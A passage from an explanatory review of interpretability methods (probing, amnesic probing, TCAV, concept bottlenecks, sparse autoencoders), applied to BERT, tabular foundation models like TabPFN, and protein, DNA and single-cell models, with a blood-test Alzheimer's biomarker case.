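$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2p_i(y_j\mid h_j)$$

where t_i is the number of labels sent after i of the S batches, and p_i is the probe trained on them.

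Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and each takes one bit to encode while the probe is still guessing. If the probe learns the pattern from the first 100 and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, the remaining 900 take 0.074 bits each, and the total is about 167 bits. If it needs 800 labels before it can do better than guess, the total is about 815 bits. The probe ends up equally accurate in both cases, but a pattern that takes few examples to learn is much more likely to be laid out clearly in the activations.

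On ELMo's first layer, a neural-network probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The difference in bits was much clearer, with the real tags taking 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was misleading because the probe did better on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The real tags still took fewer bits there, 173 kilobits against 302.

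### Removing the information

A short description length still doesn't show that the network uses the information. Belinkov and Glass cite a study of translation networks, which learn from human translations. A classifier correctly predicted a sentence's tense from the activations about 90% of the time, but the networks' translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove information about a concept from a network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. They train a linear probe for the concept and delete the directions it relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing the activation vector h with h − (w·h)w. They then train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They run the rest of the network on the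 altered activations. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

They applied this to BERT's last layer as it filled in hidden words. Probes could predict a hidden word's broad part of speech with 84.4% accuracy and whether it began a phrase with 85.5%. Removing information about part of speech cut BERT's accuracy at filling in words from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions cut it only to 54.6%. Removing information about phrase beginnings changed it from 57.7% to 56.9%, close to the 57.5% for random directions. BERT's last step therefore depended heavily on part of speech and hardly at all on phrase beginnings, even though probes predicted both with similar accuracy. The two probe accuracies are not quite comparable, though, since always guessing the most common label would score 32% for part of speech and 59% for phrase beginnings.

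Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Their method deletes only information that a linear probe can read. If a property is spread over too many directions, deleting it also destroys nearly everything else. When they removed the grammatical relations between words, accuracy fell to 4.7%, but removing random directions lowered it just as much.

### Probing a model for tables

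Researchers have used probes on networks for heart recordings and in a study of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, but the most detailed work on tables concerns TabPFN, a family of transformers that predict a target column, such as whether a patient recovered. The user supplies some rows with known targets and others without, and the model fills in the missing targets in a single pass without updating its weights (in-context learning).

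TabPFN trains on synthetic tables that a program generates from random causal models, and learns to predict each table's target column. That column serves as the label, so TabPFN is not strictly unsupervised, even though no person labels the data. TabICL, a competing model, learns in much the same way, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

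In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (January 2026) probed TabPFN v2 for quantities that a person would use to solve simple problems. They generated tables in which the target was z = αx + βy, with different coefficients α and β in each table. They gave the model each table separately, pooled the activations and trained a probe to predict α and β. The probe did badly even on its training data, which suggests that the model has no fixed place for these coefficients.

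They then combined the tables into one, with an extra column showing which pair of coefficients applied to each row. Probes now predicted the coefficients well, especially from layer 6 onwards. But this could be the "walk" problem again. Although the probe's input excluded the extra column's activations, the model can copy information between columns. A probe that can identify the group can output coefficients it memorised for that group, and the researchers suspect that something like this happened. A suitable control would assign each group two random numbers and test whether the probe predicts those equally well.

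For the target z = ab + c, a linear probe could read the product ab from the middle layers. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the model multiplies first and then adds c. A linear probe can't compute ab from a and b, because a product isn't a weighted sum, but it can compute ab as z − c if the activations already contain z and c. In related experiments, z and c could both be read by layer 5, no later than the product. So the product may be a step in the model's calculation, or the probe may be subtracting c from z. The evidence would be stronger if the product became readable in a layer where z was not.

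A trained probe could already decode the answer itself at layer 5. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to each layer, gave results close to the true answer only around layer 8. The later layers may mainly convert the answer into a form that the output step can use.

### What interventions add

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, June 2026), from the same university, changed parts of the model instead of only reading them. The version of TabPFN-2.5 it studied has 18 layers, each with three attention heads that separately move information between columns. The researchers switched off one head at a time on two synthetic problems.

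On the problem z = ab + c, head 2 in layer 0 had by far the largest effect, 0.076 standard deviations. When the target was the square of a sum of 50 columns, head 2 in layer 16 had the largest effect, 0.074. Heads with the same number in different layers have separate weights, so this result is better read as two heads than as one dominant head whose layer shifts with the task, which is how the researchers describe it. The head in layer 0 mattered on both problems, with an effect of 0.066 on the second. Another head in layer 0 focused its attention just as narrowly but had almost no effect, so a head's attention pattern alone does not show whether the model depends on it.

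The team also looked for a direction that would improve predictions when added to the activations. A direction computed on some rows made almost no difference on others. They attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model works out the task afresh from the rows it receives. If they are right, a direction found with one hospital's table may be useless for another's.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and a third model, Mitra, on 49 real classification datasets. All three are about equally accurate, but they seem to reach their predictions differently. TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote over the labelled rows, weighted by attention. For example, if a new patient's row gives 60% and 30% of its attention to two patients who recovered and 10% to one who did not, the vote is 90% for recovery. TabICLv2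 behaves as if it computes one average activation for all patients who recovered and another for all who did not, then predicts the outcome whose average is closer to the new patient's activation.

To test these descriptions, Biloš and colleagues applied each rule to every model's activations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Its own predictions | Attention vote | Nearest class average |
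|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 52.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.4 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 76.9 |

Biloš and colleagues also made TabPFNv2 spread its attention evenly over all rows in layer 9, where the vote seems to take place. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. This is strong evidence that the model needs selective attention in that layer. They present the rules as descriptions that reproduce the models' behaviour, not as literal accounts of the computation.

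In another experiment, they removed part of TabPFNv2's first block and used probes to predict the classes from layer 9. A probe trained on the intact model lost 37.6 percentage points of accuracy, but a probe trained after the removal still predicted the classes better than chance. The information was still present, but in a form the rest of the network could not use.

Studies seem to disagree about whether the early layers of these models already hold the answer. Biloš and colleagues found that probe accuracy for TabPFNv2 stayed near chance through most layers, then jumped from 47% to 78% between layers 8 and 9. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) found that early layers already support good predictions in all six models they studied, including TabPFN and TabICL. They retrained a copy of the model's output step for each layer, and such a copy can extract more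 information than a linear probe can.

The choice of training rows may also matter. Biloš and colleagues trained their probe on rows with known targets and tested it on rows without them. Balef and colleagues avoided training their probes on rows with known targets because the activations of those rows already contain the answer. A probe trained on them may learn to read the supplied answer, then fail on rows where the model has not yet computed it. A late jump in accuracy could therefore partly reflect when the activations of the two kinds of row become similar.

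These studies cover versions up to TabPFN-2.5. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer version, and the results may not carry over to it, since TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 already differ so much.

### Testing with concept vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is a method that tests whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* for image classifiers trained with labels. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, they collected pictures of striped things and random other pictures, and recorded the network's activations for both at one layer. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector v.

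Next, they take each picture of a zebra and calculate how the "zebra" output would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v. If g is the function that computes the output from the layer's activations h(x), this sensitivity is

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{g(h(x)+\epsilon v)-g(h(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla g(h(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

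Suppose a network for patient records has a layer with two neurons. The layer's average activations are (4, 3) for patients with an infection and (1, −1) for other patients. If both groups are spread equally in all directions, the direction that best separates them runs from the second average to the first. That direction is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1.

Suppose the rest of the network computes a risk score g = 2h₁ − ½h₂². Its gradient is (2, −h₂), so the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8h₂ = 1.2 − 0.8h₂. Five patients with h₂ equal to 0, 1, 1, 1 and 6 have sensitivities of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −3.6. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it is high even though their average is −0.24. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes instead. If g were a weighted sum of the activations, as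 it often is at a network's last layer, every patient would have the same sensitivity, and the score could only be 0 or 1.

Any two sets of examples produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, using a different set of random pictures for comparison each time. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In their tests, stripes mattered for zebras and the colour red for fire engines.

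TCAV needs an output that someone cares about, which a network trained without labels may lack. Deep Patient's autoencoders have no output for diabetes. A researcher could add a classifier that predicts diabetes from the 500 features, but the TCAV score would depend on both the autoencoders and the classifier.

### Presence and sensitivity

Probes and concept vectors can start from the same linear classifier, but a probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain information about a concept, while a concept vector is used to test whether the output is sensitive to movement in the concept's direction. Suppose one neuron, h₁, indicates infection perfectly, but the risk score g is equal to the activation of a second neuron, h₂. A probe can then detect infection with 100% accuracy, even though the sensitivity of g along the infection direction (1, 0) is zero.

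The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the second neuron tracks age, and the infected patients in the examples are older. The classifier may then use both neurons and produce the vector (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is then 0.6 for every patient and the TCAV score is 1, although the network's risk score does not depend on infection. Kim and colleagues saw such an association in images when they used a vector built from pictures of chief executives to rank pictures of stripes. Pinstripes came first, perhaps because executives wear suits.

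### Concepts that extend over time

In tabular data, a set of rows can represent a concept. *A General Framework for Visualizing Embedding Spaces of Neural Survival Analysis Models* (Chen, 2023) represents the concept "female" by the records of female patients. *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) extends TCAV to tables and tests it on synthetic data with known correct explanations.

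A hospital stay is harder to divide into examples, because an infection develops over hours or days. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, adapted TCAV to this case. They trained a recurrent network with labels to predict whether a patient's kidneys would be injured within the next 48 hours. The network used 70,770 input values per hour from an intensive care dataset of 47,296 adults.

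Mincu and colleagues defined each concept by a rule and a time window. For the concept "kidney injury", they chose patients whose kidneys worked normally at first and later reached the second of three stages of injury, and ended the window at that hour. The comparison patients had no injury, and their windows ended at a random hour. They tried three ways of turning a window into examples: taking the activations at the end, taking those at hours throughout the window, or subtracting the activations at the start from those at the end. Taking activations at hours throughout the last day before the injury worked best on other parts of a patient's stay. The other two methods seemed to fit the chosen hours too closely.

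The comparison group determines what the vector means. Mincu and colleagues also tested NSAIDs, painkillers that can harm the kidneys. They compared patients who had a kidney injury after receiving an NSAID with patients who had a kidney injury without receiving one. If the comparison patients had healthy kidneys, the vector would largely separate injured from uninjured patients and show little about the drug. They matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay, time until the injury and whether the patient died in hospital, to avoid errors like the one with age above.

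They measured a concept's presence by comparing the change in activations over the previous 24 hours with the concept vector, and its influence by calculating the sensitivity at each hour. In synthetic data with two invented concepts, each affecting a different output, only the relevant concept had a clear influence.

In the hospital data, the kidney injury concept influenced the predictions, as expected, because its definition overlaps with what the network predicts. The NSAID concept had a small, unclear influence. The vector may not have captured the drug's effect, or the network may hardly use it.

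A concept based on antibiotics, meant to indicate bacterial infection, influenced the predictions. But its classifier separated the two groups with only 61 to 65% accuracy, so the vector represents the concept only roughly. Some antibiotics can also damage the kidneys. The network might be responding to the infection, the drug or the doctors' suspicion that something was wrong.

No classifier for sex, which was not among the network's inputs, did reliably better than chance. Mincu and colleagues warn that this does not prove that the network ignores sex, because they may have chosen unsuitable patients or time windows.

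They also ranked single inputs by how much the prediction changed when they removed each one. The list began with a warming blanket, a nitric oxide reading and the pressure in a nitric oxide tank. A clinician could interpret "infection" more easily than such a list, if the examples really represent infection.

### Building the concepts into the network

Instead of looking for concepts in a finished network, a designer can force the network to use them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. For example, it might predict "fever", "low blood pressure" and "raised white cell count", and use only these three values to predict sepsis. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the usual training objective, due to Koh and colleagues, which minimises the average of

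$$\mathcal L\left(f(g(x)),y\right)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal L\left(g(x)_i,c_i\right)$$

Here g predicts the K concepts from the input x, and f predicts the answer from the concepts. The correct answer is y, and the correct value of concept i is c_i. The function ℒ penalises wrong predictions, and α sets how much weight the concepts get. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the design extends easily to numerical answers and concepts.

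A clinician who sees that the model has wrongly predicted "fever" can correct that value, which updates the final answer. A probe doesn't allow this kind of correction, because the network doesn't have to use the information the probe reads.

The main drawback is the number of labels required. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) points out that these models need concept labels for all the training data, and that designers must know the concepts beforehand. Labeling 20 concepts for 700,000 patients, about the number Deep Patient used, would take 14 million labels. By contrast, Kim and colleagues ran some of their tests with 30 pictures of a concept, and Mincu and colleagues built their kidney injury vector from 161 hospital stays.

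Designers have several ways to reduce this cost. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes versions that use concept vectors to add a bottleneck to a trained network, and one that names the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that some researchers use language models to label the concepts. *ShifaMind* (2026), a model that assigns diagnosis codes, trains its concepts on approximate "pseudo-labels". But if the labels are wrong, a neuron called "fever" may track something other than fever.

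Too few concepts can also make predictions worse. If the bottleneck for sepsis leaves out the patient's age, the final step can't use it. Some designers add extra neurons without assigned meanings. These improve predictions but make the bottleneck harder to interpret, as *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes. Even the named neurons can carry unintended information. A network might use 0.7 for "fever" in older patients and 0.9 in younger ones, so the fever value would also convey their age.

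It isn't obvious what counts as a concept in a table, since each column already has a name. In *TabCBM*, Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) propose what they call the first definition of a high-level concept for tabular data. Their bottleneck model can learn concepts when only some, or none, are labeled. On synthetic data, it recovered concepts the researchers had built in, and correcting wrong concept values improved its predictions. But without labels, someone still has to work out what each learned concept means.

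Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a method that lets a user correct a concept's value in a network that has no bottleneck, and updates the output to match. The method keeps the original network and needs concept labels only for a small validation set. They tested it on synthetic tabular data as well as images.

### Concepts that nobody thought to test

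Like Le and colleagues' search for a face neuron, probes and concept vectors can't find a concept that nobody thought to test. This matters most in fields where the vocabulary is incomplete, such as biology. A network trained on hospital records might represent a type of illness that doctors have not yet named, and testing for known diagnoses would not reveal it. Bottleneck models with fixed concepts are more restrictive, because their final prediction can use only those concepts.

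Choosing the concept in advance makes the claims easy to check. A researcher who names the concept and supplies the examples before looking at the results can turn out to be wrong, as Mincu and colleagues' test for sex shows. A label is harder to prove wrong when the researcher chooses it after seeing the inputs that activate a feature most. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, even random directions seemed to have clear themes. Another team can also apply the same probe or concept vector to new patients and compare the scores.

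This advantage depends on how many attempts the researcher makes. Mincu and colleagues warn that a user might keep adjusting the examples until the concept appears. Their method offers a choice of layer, time window, comparison group and way of turning the window into examples. Four options for each would give 256 combinations, and about 13 would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate even if none reflected a real effect. Researchers can avoid this by making these choices using one group of patients and reporting the result from another.

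## Features in protein, DNA and single-cell models

Biologists have spent decades recording what particular stretches of protein do and which genes work together. Researchers can use these records to interpret features of biological-data networks that they can't interpret by eye. For each entry in a learned dictionary, they can collect the proteins or genes that activate it and look for a known concept that fits, without having to choose one concept and build a probe for it.

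Protein language models learn by filling in hidden amino acids, and DNA models by predicting hidden or later letters of a DNA sequence. Single-cell models receive a list of one cell's genes and how active each one is, and learn to predict part of the list from the rest. None of this training needs human labels.

### Scoring a match

Protein databases mark which positions in a protein belong to, say, a binding site. A researcher can therefore treat a dictionary entry as a detector that is on wherever its activation exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of "on" positions that lie inside the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the entry finds. The F1 score combines the two:

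$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Entries are often much narrower than the database's concepts. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) describes an entry that activates on only two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of certain enzymes that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect but its recall is 0.011, so its F1 score is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the entry activates anywhere in it, which raises recall and F1 to 1. This is sensible, but we can't learn from the perfect score what is special about those two positions.

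Genes in a single-cell model need a different test, because the databases list sets of genes that take part in the same process. The researcher finds the 20 genes on which an entry is most active and counts how many, k, belong to a set of K genes. If there are N genes in all, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that 20 genes drawn at random would overlap with the set at least this much:

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{20}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{20-i}}{\binom{N}{20}}$$

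If 20 genes are drawn at random from 20,000, an average of 0.2 will belong to a given set of 200. The probability of three or more belonging to it is about 0.001.

That would be convincing for a single comparison, but 4,608 entries and 1,000 gene sets make 4.6 million comparisons, and about 4,600 of them would give a match this strong by chance. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the probability is no more than 0.05 × r/m, and accepts the matches up to that rank. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted matches should be false.

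The result also depends on which genes the researcher includes in N. If many of them are never active in the cells under study, an entry's top genes will overlap with sets of active genes more than the formula predicts, even if the entry means nothing in particular.

### InterPLM

Simon and Zou studied a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model with six layers that each represent an amino acid as 320 numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features on activations from five million proteins, then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the curator-reviewed part of a large protein database. To guard against chance matches, they selected feature-concept pairs with an F1 score above 0.5 in 25,000 proteins and kept those that also passed in another 25,000.

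In the best layer, 2,548 entries passed, while no layer had more than 46 neurons that passed. The entries matched up to 143 different concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), a review of tools for interpreting genetic variants, gives a lower count of 2,309 entries.

As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the procedure. No feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid. The biological matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, but a feature that detects one amino acid can come from the input alone.

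Simon and Zou consider it strong evidence for superposition that 2,548 dictionary entries passed and only 46 neurons did, but the comparison favours the dictionary. There are 32 times as many entries as neurons, so about 25% of the entries and 14% of the neurons passed. Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one that matched Swiss-Prot best, a choice they could not make for the neurons. A fairer comparison would use 10,240 random directions in the trained model, one for each dictionary entry.

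The "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, so the result supports using a dictionary there but doesn't help settle the dispute about neurons inside the MLP blocks.

Some of the entries' apparent errors may be labels missing from the database, and these cases are more persuasive than the totals. One entry activates at a single position in a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had this label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, records a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. Simon and Zou found a similar missing label for a family of enzymes that cut proteins. Another entry suggests where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound, but this is unconfirmed. These are selected examples, so we don't know what share of false positives are gaps in the database.

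Simon and Zou also intervened on three entries that activate on a repeat in collagen, where every third amino acid is glycine. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. Increasing any of the three entries at the visible glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. Increasing entries that respond to glycine in general affected predictions only at the position where they were increased. The effect of the three repeat entries on the model's output therefore matches the pattern they activate on.

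### Why DNA is harder than protein

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applies the same scoring to DNA. It uses HyenaDNA, a model trained on the human genome without labels, and compares dictionary entries with sites on chromosome 14 where transcription factors bind. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and make particular genes more or less active.

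In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain why label-free training may suit DNA that regulates genes less well than it suits proteins. Evolution tightly restricts which amino acids can change in a protein, and which can change together, so protein sequences contain strong patterns that reflect structure. In regulatory DNA, many different sequences can do the same job, and the few letters that matter are scattered among many that don't. A network trained to reconstruct this DNA can therefore learn mostly about the letters that don't matter. The same sequence can also have different effects in different cell types, which the sequence alone doesn't show. Most models of regulatory DNA therefore still learn from laboratory measurements of what the DNA does.

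Nagai and colleagues add that entries in these dictionaries often capture a fragment of a signal or merge several. Researchers usually interpret the entries through indirect evidence, such as overlap with known sites. Bulloni and colleagues warn that a feature may reflect the share of the letters G and C in the training data. DNA near the start of human genes is often rich in G and C, so an entry that measured only this share could overlap with known gene starts and be mistaken for a detector of them.

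### An atlas of two single-cell models

In March 2026, Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* described about 107,000 dictionary entries from Geneformer and scGPT, two single-cell models each trained on roughly 30 million cells. Kendiukhov trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, using the top-k rule with 32 active entries, and then used the gene-set test to compare each entry with five databases. The last row of the table comes from an intervention that tests whether an entry mainly affects the genes it seems to represent.

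| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dictionary entries in use | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Entries with a database match, by layer | 45–59% | 29–34% |
| Median specificity of interventions | 2.36 | 0.98 |

Some matches are easy to understand. One entry in Geneformer's first layer is most active on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes that a cell uses to divide. Other matches could be due to chance. The Geneformer entries have 336,067 matches in total, so at a 5% error rate about 16,800 could be false. An entry with one match is more likely to have matched only by chance than an entry with twenty.

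Kendiukhov also concludes that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. But this count adds up dictionary entries from 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within one layer the ratio is about four, because Kendiukhov chose a dictionary four times as large as the layer.

For the intervention, Kendiukhov took 50 entries with many database matches from one layer of each model, set one at a time to zero and let the rest of the network run. Specificity compares the average change in the model's output at genes that belong to the entry's matched process with the average change at all other genes:

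$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\lvert\text{mean change at matched genes}\rvert}{\lvert\text{mean change at other genes}\rvert}$$

A value of 1 means no preference. In Geneformer the median was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 entries exceeded 2. The highest value was 114.5, for an entry related to how cells specialise.

This shows that the network uses these entries, but the method partly produces the larger effect at matched genes. An entry's database match is based on the genes where it is most active, and setting the entry to zero directly changes activations only where it was active. The effect should therefore be larger at the matched genes even if the entry has no wider role in the process. A useful control would compare the change at matched genes with the change at other genes where the entry is equally active.

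The scGPT entries showed no preference. Kendiukhov attributes this to the experiment, which gave every gene an activity of 1 because the original values were no longer available. The 2.36-fold figure therefore applies only to Geneformer.

### Correlation and regulation

Biologists would especially like a single-cell model to represent which genes control which others. Suppose a transcription factor T activates genes A and B. In ordinary cells, the activity of A and B rises and falls together, so a model can use A to predict B. But disabling A in the laboratory leaves B unchanged, while disabling T reduces both. A model trained only on undisturbed cells can predict missing values well by learning that the three genes are correlated, without representing which one controls the others.

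Kendiukhov tested for control with data from K562 leukaemia cells altered by CRISPRi, a laboratory technique that turns down one chosen gene in living cells. For each of 100 genes, Kendiukhov ran 20 altered cells through Geneformer and looked for dictionary entries whose activations differed from those in unaltered cells. Turning down the gene changed the activations of at least one entry in 92 of the 100 cases.

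The other part of the test covered 48 transcription factors with known target genes. Kendiukhov checked whether the top genes of the entries that changed included the factor's targets more often than chance. This was true for 3 of the 48, and two or three would pass by chance at a 5% false-positive rate.

One explanation was that K562 cells are too uniform for the dictionary to learn about many transcription factors. Kendiukhov therefore trained new dictionaries on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. At the same layer, 5 of the 48 factors now passed, but none of the original three did. We would expect this turnover if most of the passes were luck. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not in the dictionaries.

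Geneformer's entries respond when a cell's overall state changes, but this experiment finds almost no sign that they represent which genes a factor controls. The test may be too weak to detect this. On average, fewer than three entries responded to each altered gene, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets. TRRUST, the database of targets, also covers only a fraction of the real ones, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. It would help to run the same test directly on the measured gene activity. If hardly any of the 48 factors pass, the problem may lie in the data or the database.

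A companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It removed entries from one layer and recorded the changes in later layers to map which entries influence which. About 53% of the connections between annotated entries in Geneformer link two entries that share a database term, and some resemble known sequences of events, such as DNA damage followed by a halt in cell division. But the results matched the direction of change in CRISPRi data only 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Such a map shows how the network computes, and finding a familiar biological sequence in it doesn't establish that the genes influence each other that way.

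### Testing against a known network

Nobody has a complete map of which genes control which in a real cell. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (November 2026) avoided this problem by simulating cells with 128 genes and choosing which genes controlled which. They trained scGPT from scratch on simulated normal cells, added a component that predicts the effect of altering a gene, and trained both on altered cells.

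The study used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine the model's predictions rather than its dictionary entries. This method starts from a prediction and works backwards through the network, dividing the predicted value among the activations that contributed to it. Each input gets a score for how much it supported or opposed the prediction.

The scores agreed with the true network of controls, but not much better than the model's predicted changes did on their own. The measured changes in the simulated cells agreed with that network far more closely, so the data held a good deal of information about control that the predictions and scores did not capture.

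Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then simulated a more realistic case, in which an analyst knows only which of the six most strongly affected genes an altered gene controls directly. The scores picked out these targets better than chance when the baseline was random genes or another gene's alteration. For a stricter comparison, they rewired the network at random while keeping each gene's number of controllers and targets. The scores did not match the true network significantly better than these rewired ones. The scores identified genes that change a lot, but not which of those genes the altered gene controls directly.

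The same concern applies to database matches. Some genes that are active in most cells also appear in many gene sets because biologists have studied them heavily. An entry that favours such genes would match many sets better than random genes do. Comparing its matches with those from reshuffled databases, in which every gene belongs to as many sets as before, would show how many matches this bias doesn't explain.

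The study's results on real cells were more encouraging. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the type of a blood or brain cell from the activations of existing models. The genes with the highest relevance scores included many that biologists use to recognise those cell types, and more of them than a ranking by gene activity did. For closely related blood cells, the high-scoring genes matched the known ones better when the prediction was correct. These results are consistent with those from Geneformer, because recognising a cell type requires only information about which genes are active together.

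### From a blood test to fragment length

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers used a network's features to make a prediction about new patients. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network from the company Prima Mente, learned from human DNA, including the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Its input also includes methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that help determine which genes are active. Pleiades learned first by predicting the next item in a sequence and then by reconstruction, so neither step used information about disease.

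Prima Mente then trained a separate classifier on top of Pleiades, using labelled data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The classifier combines Pleiades' activations for many DNA fragments into a description of each region of the genome, then combines these descriptions into a prediction for the person. Pleiades learned its features without labels, but training the classifier on the diagnoses determined which ones matter for predicting Alzheimer's.

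Goodfire first trained probes on the activations for single fragments. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from. Methylation and length were therefore both available to the classifier, though the probes could not show which one it used.

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the output of an Alzheimer's classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. Gradients only approximate the effect of removing a feature, so removing the nine and measuring the classifier's accuracy would be a more direct test.

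The activations also reflected fragment length. When Goodfire reduced the activations to three dimensions, the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve from short to long. The shape of the curve changed near 147 and 167 base pairs, or "letters" of DNA. A stretch of 147 base pairs wraps around one of the protein spools on which cells store DNA, and a short connecting piece brings the length to 167.

In the last step, Goodfire predicted Alzheimer's without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They then repeatedly resampled the training data and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90% of the samples. A simple weighted model of these 11 made predictions for 25 people from another cohort. The table shows its AUROC (the same metric as the AUC used for Deep Patient) and the results of similar models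 built on other measurements.

| Measurements in the model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for fragment length is better than chance, but with only 25 people, the true performance could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. The intervals overlap widely, so a larger group might change the ranking.

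Goodfire warn that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because it reflects the disease, or only because it correlates with a confounder. For example, clinics might have stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, which could change fragment lengths. The second cohort makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of the first, but can't rule out a confounder that both share. The model also failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire take this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's, though the model would also fail on Parkinson's if it had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples.

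Cancer researchers already use fragment length, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without Pleiades. Studying Pleiades gave Goodfire a reason to try fragment length before many other candidates.

### What database matches miss

Goodfire could recognise fragment length without a database that listed it, because anyone can count the letters in a fragment. Most dictionary entries don't correspond to anything so simple. A database test can't distinguish an entry that tracks a real pattern biologists have not yet described from one that tracks noise.

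Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features across layers. Curators have to establish each concept from laboratory work, which is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a standard database of short protein motifs held only about 350 in 2025. Simon and Zou also had a language model describe InterPLM's features, partly to cover those that Swiss-Prot concepts don't label.

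Kendiukhov looked for indirect evidence of what the unmatched entries in Geneformer mean. Depending on the layer, 95 to 98.5% of them share a group with matched entries, where a group is a set of entries that tend to be active together. But each layer has only 6 to 12 groups, which contain nearly all of its entries. Kendiukhov accepts that sharing a group may therefore be almost unavoidable, so it is weak evidence of what an unmatched entry means.

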